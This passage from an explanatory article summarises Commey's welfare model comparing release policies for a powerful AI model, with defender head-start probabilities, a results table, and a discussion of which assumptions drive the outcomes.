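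Commey also derives the chance that selected defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. In the baseline, defenders take about five months on average. A two-week head start, like the one Z.ai planned, gives them about a 9% chance of finishing in time. A four-month head start, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, gives them about a 50% chance. Even an unlimited head start gives them only a 72% chance, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

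The model ranks the policies by subtracting harm from benefits over time, discounting later years, and subtracting a one-time penalty for losses that result from being unable to recall the weights. Commey calculated the best policy for one baseline and for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, then repeated the calculation with wider input ranges.

| Policy | Baseline welfare | Best in, main ranges | Best in, wider ranges |
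|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defenders first, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey stresses that the percentages are shares of the chosen combinations, not probabilities that a policy is right. Widening the ranges nearly doubles the share for controlled access, so the shares depend heavily on the analyst's choices. The winning policy in the baseline gives defenders a head start of 1.72 years, but this isn't a recommendation either, because the model allows a head start of at most two years.

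The results are more informative about which inputs matter. Controlled access is the better option in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. The speed of sophisticated attackers has a smaller effect. As they get faster at finding substitutes, the share for controlled access falls from 25.3% to 12.9%. The choice therefore depends more on how many amateurs a release would enable than on how soon a foreign intelligence service would have got the model anyway.

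Two assumptions probably favour open release with safeguards too much. Safeguards are assumed to deter 62% of opportunistic misuse in the baseline and at least 30% in the main ranges. But sophisticated users can remove the safeguards and post the altered models for amateurs to download, so deterrence could be far below 30%.

The second is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. Commey acknowledges that this rules out common shocks. A rival's open release is such a shock, because everyone can download the weights on the same day. If most substitutes arrive that way, withholding delays attackers and defenders by nearly the same amount, and the advantage it gives attackers mostly disappears. Any remaining advantage comes from how fast each group can use the model. In a separate test where both groups received the weights at the same time, immediate release with safeguards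 beat a head start for defenders only if defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers did.

Commey lists six unmeasured inputs, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from attackers who could act only because of a public release. AISI's gap of several months doesn't measure the first, because it is the time between two releases, not the time any particular group needs to get hold of a model and use it.
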